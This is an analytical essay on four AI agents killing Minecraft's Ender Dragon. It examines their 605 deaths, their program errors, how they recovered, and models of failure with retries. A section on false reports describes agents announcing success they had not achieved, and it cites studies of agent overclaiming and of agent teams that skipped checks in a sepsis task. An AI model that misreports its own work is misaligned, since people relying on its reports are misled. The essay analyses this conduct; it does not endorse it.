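The End has no exit until the dragon is dead, so a player who wants to leave earlier has to die and respawn. Jumping off the island into the void is a quick way to do it. Faldor and colleagues note that human players use this shortcut too.

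The dragon sometimes got stuck. The agents worked out that it would reset if the game unloaded the End, which required every player to leave. About 17 and a half hours into the run, all four jumped into the void within six minutes to reset it.

One decision therefore added four deaths to the total, but the episode barely stands out because the team averaged about two deaths every six minutes.

There were probably other deliberate deaths, since the agents wrote down leaving the End as their standard remedy for a stuck dragon. The log doesn't show how many, because a player who jumps into the void and one who slips get the same message, "fell out of the world". Somebody would have to read the program the agent was running to tell them apart. In older versions of the game, the message could also mean that somebody had used a server command to kill the player, according to *Death message for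 /kill*, an entry in the bug tracker of Minecraft's maker, Mojang. Mojang fixed this in version 1.20, and the agents played 1.20.4.

If monsters killed the agents at least 303 times, at most 302 of the deaths can have been deliberate jumps. Even on the extremely generous assumption that all 302 were, the agents died unintentionally about 11 times an hour, or once every 22 minutes for each agent. The total of 605 therefore overstates the agents' failures because it includes deliberate deaths, but most of the deaths were unintentional.

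The deliberate deaths were also partly related to failure, because the four agents were resetting a fight they did not yet know how to win. They jumped about three and a half hours before one of them worked out how to destroy the crystals.

### A death could cost minutes or hours

The agents' instructions made the dragon's defeat "the only criterion" and allowed any means within the rules of survival mode. The objective included no penalty for dying, so a death mattered only if it slowed the team down. An agent could therefore sensibly take risks that a player attached to their equipment would avoid.

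The total counts a minor setback, such as a death near a bed, the same as a major one. For example, the death of the agent carrying twelve blaze powder contributed to the six-hour delay before the first eyes of ender.

When another agent drowned carrying all twelve eyes of ender, a teammate recovered them with two and a half minutes to spare. Losing them could have delayed the team more than dozens of deaths near a bed.

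One mistake can also produce several deaths. A player who respawns without armor and runs straight to their dropped items is easy to kill again, perhaps by the same monster. An assessor might reasonably count three such deaths as one failure.

But a team can also fail badly without any agent dying. In the Nether, a ghast (a large flying monster) destroyed a pile of the agents' dropped items with a fireball. In the End, the agents took more than seven hours after the first one arrived to find a way to destroy the crystals. If they had spent those hours in a sealed room, they would have died much less often but been no closer to winning.

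Time lost would be a better measure than deaths. For each death, an assessor could measure how long the player took to return to the same place with equivalent equipment. This would take much more work than counting lines in a log, but the agents' programs often printed their position and inventory, so the researchers' records probably contain enough to estimate the time lost.

### The programs that ended in errors

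Faldor and colleagues report that 22% of the agents' 2,783 programs, or about 612, ended in an error. The similarity to the 605 deaths is a coincidence. Adding the two numbers could count some failures twice, because a program may end in an error when its player dies halfway through.

An error usually sets an agent back much less than a bad death. If the failed programs used as many tokens as the others, they accounted for about $114 of the $520. Not all of that was wasted, since an agent can often use an error message to fix its code. Human programmers also often run code that fails, so a 22% failure rate is not alarming in itself.

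The other 78% may include programs that failed at their task, because a program can search for iron, find none and finish without an error. One agent's program falsely announced a success in the chat. Two minutes later the agent corrected it and blamed an "unguarded script branch", meaning the code could send the message without first checking the result. A program with this kind of bug can also finish without an error.

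Programs could also run past their time limit. To deal with this, the agents wrote a counter that made leftover code stop itself, and more than half of their programs referred to it. Faldor and colleagues don't say whether a program that ran out of time counts as an error.

Measuring how often the programs worked would require comparing what each one was supposed to do with what happened in the game. A random sample of 100 of the 2,783 programs would give the success rate to within about 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence.

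### What Easy difficulty does to the count

Tom's Hardware wrote that the agents died 605 times "even on Easy". They very likely would have died more often on a harder setting, but nobody can calculate the difference from this run.

The difference in damage depends on the monster. This table gives the number of hits needed to kill an unarmored player at full health, calculated from the wiki's damage figures and ignoring healing:

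| Attacker | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zombie | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Blaze, at close range | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Enderman | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Ender Dragon, direct attack | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The weakest monsters used to do more damage on Easy than on Normal. Mojang's *Silverfish do more damage to players on easy difficulty than on normal* describes a bug in which a silverfish bite did 1.5 points of damage on Easy and 1 on Normal. The bug was fixed long before the version the agents played.

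Even a complete list of which monster caused each death would not be enough to convert the total from one difficulty level to another, because it would leave out the fights that the agents survived. Three hits from an enderman kill an unarmored player on Normal, but the player survives them on Easy and no death is logged. The agent that killed the dragon finished with 2.5 health points, so slightly more damage could have killed it before it won.

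A harder difficulty setting would not have made lava or the void deadlier. The agents might also have noticed that fights were more dangerous and avoided more of them.

Monsters also behave differently on the harder settings. On Hard, zombies can break down doors, according to a difficulty mod's creator on CurseForge, a site where players share modifications to the game. A villager killed by a zombie never becomes one on Easy, does so half the time on Normal and always does on Hard, according to the Minecraft Wiki. The agents set up their first base in a village, so they might have lost a fairly safe place to store things and sleep.

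More deaths would also have made the run longer, which would have left more time for further deaths. The agents might never have finished, in which case the total would have depended on when the researchers stopped the run. The researchers would have to run the agents on Normal difficulty to find out how many deaths there would be.

### No human baseline

Faldor and colleagues compare the agents' time with human times but don't give a death rate for people, so the 605 deaths have no human baseline.

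Individual players' stories don't provide a baseline for the 605 deaths. In PC Gamer's *The Minecraft Experiment, day 10*, a writer who started a new world after every death had died nine times by the tenth world. The causes included a creeper on the first night and falls from a mountain and into lava. At the other extreme, Digital Trends' *Streamer's five-year hardcore Minecraft run is ended by a baby zombie* reports that the streamer Philza survived for five years in Hardcore mode before a baby zombie killed him.

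Both players were also trying to stay alive, because dying would end their game in that world. The agents had much less reason to be careful. Four people who knew the game well and played under the agents' rules would probably still die much less often than once every 11 minutes each, but that is a guess.

Researchers could easily replace the guess with a measurement. They could ask teams of four to kill the dragon on Easy, then check each player's total deaths and time played on Minecraft's statistics screen.

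## How the agents recovered, and what they were slow to fix

The agents usually recovered within minutes when a failure was obvious and its cause was easy to find. They took hours when they had to replace lost materials or when the cause was harder to find. In the End, they fought for more than seven hours before one of them pointed out that the crystals were healing the dragon.

Recovering from a failure can involve noticing it, finding its cause, repairing the damage and preventing a repeat. An agent can be good at one of these and bad at another, so an assessor should look at each separately. Faldor and colleagues describe several failures in enough detail to do this. They call the agents by their player names, which are janesick, auratian, gyldenia and bulicame.

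The researchers had asked for some of the good behavior. In their general instructions, they told the agents to verify the result of every action, test new tools on short tasks before trusting them, and write down workarounds so that no obstacle would stop them twice. The instructions didn't cover what might go wrong in Minecraft or what to do about it.

### Recovering the eyes of ender

On the way to the stronghold, auratian drowned while carrying all twelve of the team's eyes of ender. The server announces every death, so the agents needed no skill to notice this one. Both janesick and auratian sent bulicame the exact location of the eyes and the minute they would disappear. When auratian died, bulicame was only eight blocks away, and it picked up all twelve eyes with two and a half minutes left of the five before they would disappear.

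The rescue was more likely to fail than the distance suggests. Chat messages reach an agent in the output of its next program, and each agent started a program only every 141 seconds on average. If bulicame had been in the middle of a long program, it could easily have read the messages too late.

It's less clear that the team prevented a repeat. After the rescue, bulicame held all twelve eyes, so a death in the wrong place could have lost the whole set again. The agents wrote a background loop that kept a character afloat in water, but Faldor and colleagues don't say whether the loop came before or after auratian drowned.

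Quick repairs are common in other settings too. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents usually recognized their own errors about one step after the errors began. The median recovery took two steps for every model. Some recoveries took much longer, particularly on web tasks, and the median excludes errors that the agents never fixed.

### Fixes that spread through the team

Nineteen minutes into the run, gyldenia warned the others about a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting and explained how to avoid it. A helper function (a reusable piece of code) containing the fix appears in 655 programs, or 24% of the total, and all four agents used it. The other three therefore didn't have to work out a solution themselves.

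The most widely used fix was the counter that stopped code still running after its program's time limit. Without it, an agent might order its character to flee from a monster while an older program was still walking the character toward a mine.

Such a counter usually gives each new program a higher number than the last. An older program regularly compares its number with the latest one and stops if they differ. The agents' counter appears in 1,519 programs, 55% of the total. One of them located the stronghold, and each time it measured an eye's flight, it checked whether it should stop.

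Altogether, the agents kept 146 pieces of code and stored information available from one program to the next. Of these, 42 were helper functions, and others handled timed walking and counting items.

These totals show that the agents reused their fixes, but not how well the fixes worked. Over the whole run, 22% of programs still ended in an error. A drop in crafting errors after gyldenia's warning would be much better evidence that the agents were preventing errors than the number of programs containing the helper, and anyone with the logs could check for one.

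### Six hours to bring home blaze powder

Collecting ender pearls went fairly smoothly because three of the agents built shelters with ceilings two blocks high and let the endermen come to them. An enderman teleports toward a player who looks at it, but it is nearly three blocks tall, so it couldn't fit inside.

Blaze powder was much harder to bring back. When janesick burned to death, it lost twelve, enough for a full set of eyes for the portal. A ghast's fireball destroyed another pile of items.

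The team understood the ghast attack quickly, and auratian set a rule for everyone. Two minutes later, janesick posted the root cause and a fix. But the items were still lost, and replacing materials could take the agents hours even when they recovered the knowledge they needed in minutes.

An agent doing software work can sometimes undo its mistakes. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that regularly saves the agent's context and environment together. The agent can return to an earlier state, keep what it learned from the failed attempt and try again. This raised the success rate on long tasks in the paper's experiments. The Minecraft server went back to a save only after the server itself had failed, so the agents could not undo a death.

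To make the trip safer, the agents built a shelter they called the South Pillbox beside the blazes, and they used basalt to patch a hole that a ghast had blown in their bridge over a lava lake.

Faldor and colleagues don't say when each loss happened, so we can't tell how much of the six hours the agents spent replacing lost powder. We also don't know whether they began to carry less powder at a time, which would have reduced the amount lost in the next death even if they had become no better at surviving.

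### Two false reports

The agent auratian retracted its program's false announcement of success after two minutes. One second after burning to death, janesick claimed to have brought back its blaze powder, and gyldenia pointed out the contradiction within three minutes.

Both reports probably came from messages that the agents had written into their programs in advance. The agent auratian itself attributed its report to faulty code. For janesick this is an inference from the timing, since one second is very little time for a model to learn of a death and write a message.

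The corrections came about as fast as they reasonably could have. At the average pace, an agent starts one or two programs in three minutes, so gyldenia may have raised the problem almost as soon as it saw the report.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) defines false success as an agent claiming it has finished a task when the state of its environment shows that it hasn't. On AppWorld, a set of tasks involving everyday apps, false success accounted for 75.8% of failures among agents that explicitly announce when they have finished. The paper also found that language models judge these claims poorly because they treat a confident closing message as evidence that the work is done.

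In a team, one agent can base its plans on another's false report. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites Anthropic's acknowledgment that its Opus 5 model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". If the Minecraft agents had believed janesick, they might have waited at home for powder that didn't exist.

We can't calculate a rate of false reports from the two that were corrected, because we don't know how many others nobody corrected. The agents sent so few chat messages that a researcher with the server log could check every factual claim in them, probably within a few days.

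### Do agents check less when they work in a team?

They did in most of the tests in *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), which compared a single agent with a team of nine on five of Anthropic's Claude models. The team had one manager, who divided the work into eight parts, and eight programmers, who could not message each other. The experiment included about 30 runs for each combination of model and setup.

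In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000.

The test had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Catching 27 would cost at least $1,445 per patient (calculated from the stated prices), so the agents could not meet both goals and had to choose which one to give up.

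Teams of agents running Mythos Preview, the most capable model, had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's, so they missed 16 or 17 more patients on this test. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. Here Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A model's result on one task therefore did not reliably predict how its teams would behave on another.

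Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, where each member of a group leaves a problem for somebody else. They had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program, discovered harm to patients and tried to fix it. Then they calculated how much of each setup's advantage over the ordinary team disappeared after they accounted for those three behaviors. These are the results for the sepsis task, across all five models:

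| Setup | Gain over the ordinary team, in percentage points | Share explained by testing, discovering and fixing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15.2 | 6% |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | 31.8 | 62% |

The safety lead was one programmer who was responsible for the whole system and allowed to change anyone's code. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The evidence for diffusion of responsibility is weaker in the recommender task, where the three behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

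The Minecraft team worked under easier conditions than the sepsis teams. It had one goal, with no competing safety target, and its agents shared a group chat and were not each confined to one part of the job. When gyldenia challenged janesick's report, it was checking a claim about another agent's work, which the programmers in the sepsis teams often failed to do.

We can't tell from one caught error whether the four agents checked their results more or less often than one agent would have. To find out, researchers would have to run a single Argon agent on the same task and compare how often it checked.

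### The fight in the End

Players arrive in the End on a small platform away from the main island. The agents built a bridge to the island and a staircase up its cliff. The dragon kept killing them, and between attempts they studied its internal state and wrote rules for the next one:

- Never wait on the arrival platform.
- Approach the dragon only while it is perched.
- If the dragon gets stuck, leave the End to reset it.

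These were sensible responses to what the agents had seen. They helped the agents reach the dragon and survive the approach, but none addressed why the dragon's health kept returning. About four hours into the fight, all four agents jumped into the void to reset a stuck dragon, then went back to fighting it in much the same way.

About 21 hours into the run, auratian pointed out that the crystals were healing the dragon to full health. It then worked out how to reach them without a pickaxe:

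1. Stand beside a pillar and stack dirt underfoot until level with the crystal.
2. Punch the crystal.
3. Dig back down through the dirt by hand.

This plan suited a team that died so often, because an agent that had just lost all its equipment could dig up dirt in the Overworld and come back with everything it needed.

From then on, the team destroyed a crystal every 28 minutes on average, and gyldenia destroyed six of the ten. The dragon died 39 minutes after the last crystal was destroyed, when bulicame, itself close to death, landed the final blow.

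If the agents had started on the crystals as soon as they arrived, they might have finished up to seven and a half hours sooner, about a quarter of the run. The saving would probably have been smaller, because they would still have needed the bridge, the staircase and some practice at surviving.

Recovering at all was a good result by the standards of other agents. *SecondChance* (2026) tests recovery by restoring the situation immediately after a mistake that an agent made in an earlier attempt, so that every agent faces the same problem. The best model completed only 16% of the recoveries unaided and 27% with guidance on the repair. The Minecraft agents had the advantage of unlimited retries.

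### Why a well-known fact took seven hours to use

Minecraft guides routinely tell players to destroy the crystals first, so Argon's training data almost certainly included this advice. Faldor and colleagues don't explain the delay, so the following explanations are all inferences.

The agents may well have overlooked the crystals as the reason for the dragon's full health, since auratian identified them as the reason before finding a way up. They may also have had no good way to reach the crystals. Human players often shoot them with a bow, but the agents had no add-on for aiming one. That auratian stressed not needing a pickaxe suggests somebody had thought one was necessary.

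Language models often fail to act on things they know. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), an early example of research on this "knowing-doing gap", asked Google's small Gemma2 27B model to calculate which option a standard decision rule favored and then choose it. The model's reasoning was correct 89% of the time, but it didn't reliably make the matching choice. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in simple grid worlds, where models often represented useful information more reliably than they acted on it.

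The agents seem to have had more trouble choosing what to do next in the End than acting once they had the right plan. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) studied a fast model that acts without much deliberation and found that it read its situation almost perfectly. Telling it the next sub-goal raised its score by 16 points, while giving it more facts did not produce that gain. Argon does deliberate, so the comparison is loose, but auratian's message gave its teammates a sub-goal as well as a fact.

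The agents may also have settled too early on fighting the dragon directly. *OdysseyArena* (2026) examined 47 failures by an older Google model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview. In 38 of them, the model settled on a poor strategy without properly testing alternatives. In 27, it gathered the relevant evidence but failed to use it, and some failures fell into both groups. The Minecraft agents could read the dragon's health, and each small improvement in their tactics may have made the overall approach seem worth continuing.

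The agents must have noticed that the dragon wasn't dying, but noticing a problem is often easier than fixing it. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) had six computer-use agents resume their own failed attempts at different points after the original mistake. Most runs still failed after the agent had recognized that something was wrong. The effects of a mistake became easier to see over time, but its cause became harder to identify once it had dropped out of the agent's recent history.

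Diffusion of responsibility could also have contributed. The agents had settled into roles such as gathering supplies and making tools, and perhaps none of them saw it as their job to ask why the whole plan wasn't working.

### What the agents may have forgotten

To notice that the dragon always healed, an agent had to compare several attempts, and compaction may have removed the details. By a rough estimate, each agent compacted its history at least 27 times. This assumes that the history grew steadily from almost nothing to twice its average length before each compaction, and it ignores the text the game returned.

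*KVMem* (2026) explains the problem mathematically. If C is the process that turns a history H into a summary, two different histories can have the same summary:

C(H₁) = C(H₂), even though H₁ ≠ H₂

Suppose the agents badly hurt the dragon in one attempt and it healed, while in another they barely hurt it. A summary could describe both attempts as "attack failed, dragon at full health". An agent that reads only the summary can't tell whether the likely problem is the crystals healing the dragon or the agents' weak weapons.

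Repeated compaction makes this worse, because each summary may leave out more of the last one. But *You don't need long context* (2026) found that agents can complete long tasks without keeping their entire history in context. They can store it elsewhere and look up what they need. This only helps an agent that knows what to look for, and one that didn't suspect the crystals might never have searched its old logs for the dragon's health.

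Bad summaries can also make agents repeat work. During the training described in *T1* (2026), a configuration problem caused 98.3% of full-summary attempts to fail, leaving the agents with only a short fragment of their history. They redid finished tasks, and their average number of turns rose from 22 to 30.

A summary can also preserve a mistake. If janesick had compacted its history before gyldenia's correction, "returned with twelve blaze powder" could have gone into the summary as a fact. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) proposes removing any entry that doesn't come from the environment's output or from memory the agent had already saved. That check would catch an invented inventory, unless it mistook the program's own chat message for evidence from the game.

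Forgetting may have helped the Minecraft agents play better, because it kept some of their hundreds of deaths and failed programs out of their context. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models make more mistakes when their context contains their own earlier mistakes, and that asking them to check their work doesn't completely solve this. Showing a small model only its most recent turns improved its performance on a task where it didn't need the older ones.

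Someone with the researchers' records could narrow down the explanations for the delay by searching the agents' programs, messages and notes from before hour 21 for the word "crystal". Early plans to destroy the crystals would suggest that the agents lacked a way to do it. If the word never came up, they probably weren't using what the model knew. If an agent wrote about the healing but stopped mentioning it after a compaction, memory loss would be the most likely cause.

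## Why hundreds of failures did not end the run

The agents could retry almost everything that went wrong and kept most of what they had completed, so failures used up time and tokens but didn't end the run. If a single failure had been enough to end it, they would have had no realistic chance of killing the dragon.

### If every program had to work

Suppose an agent has to complete n steps, succeeds at each one with probability p, and gets only one attempt at each. Its chance of completing them all is p multiplied by itself n times, or pⁿ. Faldor and colleagues report that 22% of the agents' 2,783 programs ended in an error. With a 78% success rate and no second attempts, the chance of getting through all of them would have been (calculated from those totals):

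0.78²⁷⁸³ ≈ 10⁻³⁰⁰

If a single error had ended the run, the agents would have been about as likely to finish as someone is to win a one-in-a-million lottery 50 times in a row. To have an even chance, they could have made only one error in about 4,000 programs.

The formula assumes that p is the same at every step, that the steps are independent, and that the agent never corrects a mistake. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* uses the same assumptions to show that an agent can complete ln(s) / ln(p) steps with probability s. With a 50% chance of success, an agent can complete fewer than 3 steps at 78% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. A small improvement in accuracy can therefore make much longer tasks possible.

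Developers can also catch errors before they do damage. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed a 20-disk puzzle in over a million steps without a mistake. The system generated several answers at each step and chose among them by vote. After the first three rounds of voting, the number of undecided steps fell exponentially, so the difficult steps added very little to the cost.

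The Minecraft agents did nothing of the kind. When a program failed, they tried again.

### When an agent can retry a failed step

If an agent can repeat a step until it works, and each attempt succeeds with probability p, it needs 1/p attempts on average, or 1.28 when p is 78%. The chance that it is still stuck after m attempts is (1 − p)ᵐ, which shrinks quickly as m grows.

About 2,171 of the agents' programs ran without an error. If each of these was a necessary step, and the 612 errors were failed attempts at the same steps, the errors added 28% to the number of programs. With up to ten attempts at each step, the agents would have had a 99.94% chance of completing all 2,171, at the same error rate that gave a chance of 10⁻³⁰⁰ without retries.

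(This generously counts every program that ran without an error as a success.)

Retrying small steps also makes the total number of programs fairly predictable, because good and bad luck average out over thousands of them. In this model, the total would typically vary by only about 28 programs, or 1%, from one run to another. So ordinary coding errors don't explain why the agents took 27 hours.

The model applies only if every attempt has some chance of working. In the End, the agents spent more than seven hours attacking a dragon that the crystals kept healing. If their chance of killing it that way was close to zero, another hundred attempts would have made little difference. They needed a different plan, and retrying helped only by giving them time to find one.

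### When a failure destroys earlier progress

Some failures set the agents back by much more than one attempt, such as a death while carrying a load of blaze powder home from the Nether.

Suppose a trip has five steps, such as crossing a bridge or killing a blaze, and each attempt at a step succeeds half the time. With only one attempt at each step, the agent would complete the trip about 3% of the time. If it could retry failed steps without losing progress, it would always finish eventually, after an average of ten attempts across the five steps.

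Now suppose that some failures send the agent back to the first step. If r is the chance that any one attempt ends this way, the average number of attempts is

((1 + r/p)ⁿ − 1) / r

This gives the following averages for p = 0.5:

| Share of failures that destroy all progress | Five steps | Ten steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 | 20 |
| One in five | 15 | 52 |
| Half | 26 | 227 |
| All | 62 | 2,046 |

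Doubling a trip from five steps to ten roughly doubles the number of attempts when failures rarely destroy anything, but multiplies it by 33 when every failure does. An agent that could store its items safely halfway through the ten steps would need 124 attempts instead of 2,046.

Once the 15 ender pearls were in the agents' shared chest, no death could destroy them. The blaze powder could still be lost if an agent died before bringing it home.

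In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the economist Simon (1962) illustrated the same point with two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, who each build watches from 1,000 parts. Tempus has to start the watch again after any interruption, while Hora builds stable groups of ten parts and loses only the group in progress. Simon estimated that if there were a 1% chance of an interruption at each part, Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora. The formula above gives about 2,000 times, because Simon's shortcut counts only half the time that Hora spends on a typical group.

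Computer scientists have studied this problem because machines crash in the middle of long jobs. In *Asymptotic Behavior of Total Times For Jobs That Must Start Over*, Asmussen, Fiorini and colleagues (2007) distinguished between resuming a job where it stopped, replacing it with another job, and restarting it from the beginning. They proved that if job lengths have no upper limit, restarting always produces a "heavy tail", meaning that a few jobs take many times longer than the average.

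A common solution is checkpointing, which divides a job into parts so that, after a failure, the system can resume from the last part it completed (*Asymptotic efficiency of restart and checkpointing*, 2018).

The Minecraft server's regular saves preserved the world through six restarts during the run, about one every four and a half hours. If each restart had wiped the world, and restarts had come at random at that rate, the team would have needed an average of 76 days to get 27 hours without a restart.

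The researchers could have made deaths even less of a setback by turning on keepInventory, a game rule that, according to the Minecraft Wiki, lets players keep everything they are carrying when they die. The agents lost items when they died, so the rule was off.

### Ord's half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a model of long tasks that resembles pⁿ but uses time instead of steps. The agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Its chance of success is

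S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

where t is the time a person would need and T is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks.

The data came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents. It had given agents 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, and estimated how long each would take a skilled person. The best agent at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded half the time on tasks that would take a person 59 minutes and 80% of the time on 15-minute tasks. Ord's formula predicts 19 minutes for the 80% figure, which he considered close enough given the noise in the data.

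The formula didn't fit people nearly as well. They completed about half of the 90-minute tasks. With a constant failure rate, they would have completed 0.4% of the 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. (Ord's paper gives the prediction as 6.25%, which is the figure for six hours.) Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the graph combined people of different ability.

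The time in the formula is human working time. In a January note, METR (2026) stressed that an agent's 50% "time horizon" is not how long it can work on its own, since agents usually finish much faster than people. So the Minecraft agents' 27 hours of play don't give them a 27-hour time horizon. To place the run on METR's scale, someone would have to measure how long people take to do the same task.

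### Later tests of the half-life

Ord's model implies that an agent is as likely to fail in the last minute of a task as in the first. Hamilton (2026) tested this by fitting METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ)

Here λ sets the time scale and k describes how the failure rate changes. The rate is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found k below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. In response, Ord abandoned the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

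But the Weibull curve fitted no better than the logistic curve METR uses. In a March note, METR (2026) compared several curves by how well they predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. A logistic curve with one slope for all agents did best, and the Weibull was among several that came close. The choice of curve matters most at high success rates. According to Ord, the longest task an agent can complete 99% of the time is one-twentieth as long on the Weibull curve as on the logistic one.

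Human time may also be a poor measure of how hard a task is for an AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found, across 228 tasks and 26 AI models, that tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than moving from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

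Zhao (2026) points out in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the failure rate pooled across tasks can fall even if it doesn't fall within any single task, because some tasks are harder than others.

Suppose half of the tasks give an agent a 50% chance of failing in each hour, and the other half a 10% chance. In the first hour, it fails at 30% of the tasks. Most of the remaining tasks are easy ones, so its failure rate drops to 24% in the second hour. The average rate falls even though the rate for each task stays the same.

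Zhao addresses this by looking at repeated runs of the same task. If an agent nearly always passes some tasks and nearly always fails others of the same length, much of the apparent decline in the failure rate comes from differences between tasks. Zhao applied this to METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling failure rate for any model. The rate seemed to rise for the five most capable models in the older of two data releases. No such rise was clear in the newer release when Zhao used only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions.

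These results depend on assumptions that the data can't confirm, including that the runs of a task are independent. Nobody can yet say with confidence whether agents become more or less likely to fail as a task goes on.

### Why the half-life doesn't fit a task with retries

Ord suggested that a constant failure rate could arise if a task consists of many subtasks and failing any one fails the whole task. The Minecraft agents, however, failed at subtasks hundreds of times and still won.

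METR scores an attempt by its final result, so an agent that introduces a bug and fixes it before the end can still pass. Scored this way, the Minecraft run was one successful attempt. Putting the 605 deaths or the 612 program errors into Ord's formula would treat every setback as the end of the task.

With retries, extra time also has the opposite effect. In Ord's model, a longer task gives the agent more opportunities to fail. An agent that can keep trying has more opportunities to succeed. If it completes a certain kind of step once every m minutes on average, its chance of having completed one after t minutes is

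1 − e^(−t/m)

Once the agents knew how to reach the crystals, they destroyed one every 28 minutes on average. If their chance of success stayed constant, they had a 35% chance of destroying the next crystal within 12 minutes and a 99% chance within two hours.

Ord's model could still describe tasks like this one if "failure" meant only an event that ended the attempt, such as the agents giving up or the researchers stopping them. Neither happened, so this run had no failure from which to estimate a half-life.

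### If the agents had only one life

A constant failure rate is a more natural starting assumption for Minecraft's Hardcore mode. A player who dies in that mode can only watch the world afterward, according to *Hardcore mode for Bedrock Edition* on the game's official site.

Each agent died 5.6 times an hour on average. If deaths had occurred at random at a constant rate, an agent's chance of surviving for an hour would have been e^(−5.6), or about 0.4%, and it would have had an even chance of dying within seven and a half minutes. The team got its first blaze rods after 4 hours and 17 minutes, and the chance of any of the four agents surviving that long would have been about one in five billion.

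This is only an illustration, because the real deaths were neither evenly spread nor all accidental:

- The agents chose some of their deaths. Monsters caused at least 303 of the 605, and if we count only those, the chance of surviving an hour rises to about 6%.
- Deaths came in clusters, since one mistake could lead to several. If each fatal mistake led to three deaths on average, there were only about 202 such mistakes, and the chance of surviving an hour without making one is about 16%.

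Together, both adjustments raise the chance of surviving an hour to 40%, but the chance of surviving all 27 hours would still be about one in 90 billion.

With one life, the agents would probably also have played differently. They might have stayed out of the Nether until they were well equipped, and they certainly wouldn't have jumped into the void to reset the dragon. Nobody knows how much safer this would have made them. The calculation shows that they could not have won with one life by playing as they did, but they might have won by playing more carefully.

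### What made failure cheap

Five features of the game and the setup kept the cost of failure low:

- **Respawning.** A dead character came back, and the agent controlling it lost none of its notes, code or knowledge of the game.
- **A world that kept its progress.** Chests, bridges and portals survived the death of whoever had built them, and destroyed crystals stayed destroyed.
- **Quick and exact feedback.** Half of the programs finished within 33.5 seconds, so an agent could usually find out from the output that something had failed before it had wasted much time. The healing crystals were an exception, since no error message pointed to them.
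- **No deadline.** Killing the dragon was the only criterion, however long it took. After 24 hours, some of the crystals were still standing, so a one-day limit would have turned the same run into a failure. The Observer's instructions even allowed it to step in if the agents hit a usage quota.
- **Automatic saves.** A server crash could erase only a few minutes of play.

Keeping the world's state after each death probably mattered most in the final fight. At the run's average death rate, agents would have died about ten times in the 28 minutes it took to destroy each crystal. If every death had restored the crystals, the team would have had about a one in 30,000 chance of destroying even one before an agent died.

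## How the run compares with other AI agents in long games

Other AI agents have killed the Ender Dragon. Agents have also finished the role-playing game Pokémon Blue, the puzzle game Portal and NetHack, a dungeon game in which death is permanent. The conditions of these wins differed too much from the Gemini 4 Argon team's to show which agents played best.

| Game and model | Agents | Tools and help | Difficulty and map | Attempts | Time | Deaths | Token cost |
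| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minecraft, Gemini 4 Argon | 4 | Standard Mineflayer, pathfinding plugin | Easy, random map | 1 | 27h14 | 605 | $520 |
| Minecraft, Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 37 high-level tools | Normal, map unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Minecraft, planner and action model | Unknown | Unknown | Peaceful, fixed speedrun map | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
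| Pokémon Blue, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | Game data, map notes, helper agents | Standard game | Unknown | Just over 800 hours, then about 406 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Portal, GPT-6 Astra | 1 | Software that pauses the game and presses buttons | Standard game | Unknown | About 24 hours | Unknown | Under $600 |
| NetHack, GPT-6 Astra | 1 | Tools the agent wrote itself, game's source code | Dwarven Valkyrie, random dungeon | 3 | 37,140 turns, hours unknown | None in the winning game | Unknown |

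The people who ran these agents may well have some of the figures marked unknown.

### What has to match

An assessor comparing two runs should check the model, the tools people wrote for it, the difficulty, the map, the number of agents and the number of attempts, because any one of these can affect the result more than how well the agents played.

The same model can get very different results with different tools. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on NetHack both with basic actions, chosen one at a time, and with skills written as code, each of which carried out many moves. The model made 4.64% progress through the game on average with the skills, compared with 1.78% with the basic actions. The skills also cut the cost of a game from $50.41 to $6.44, because the model used about a seventh as many tokens.

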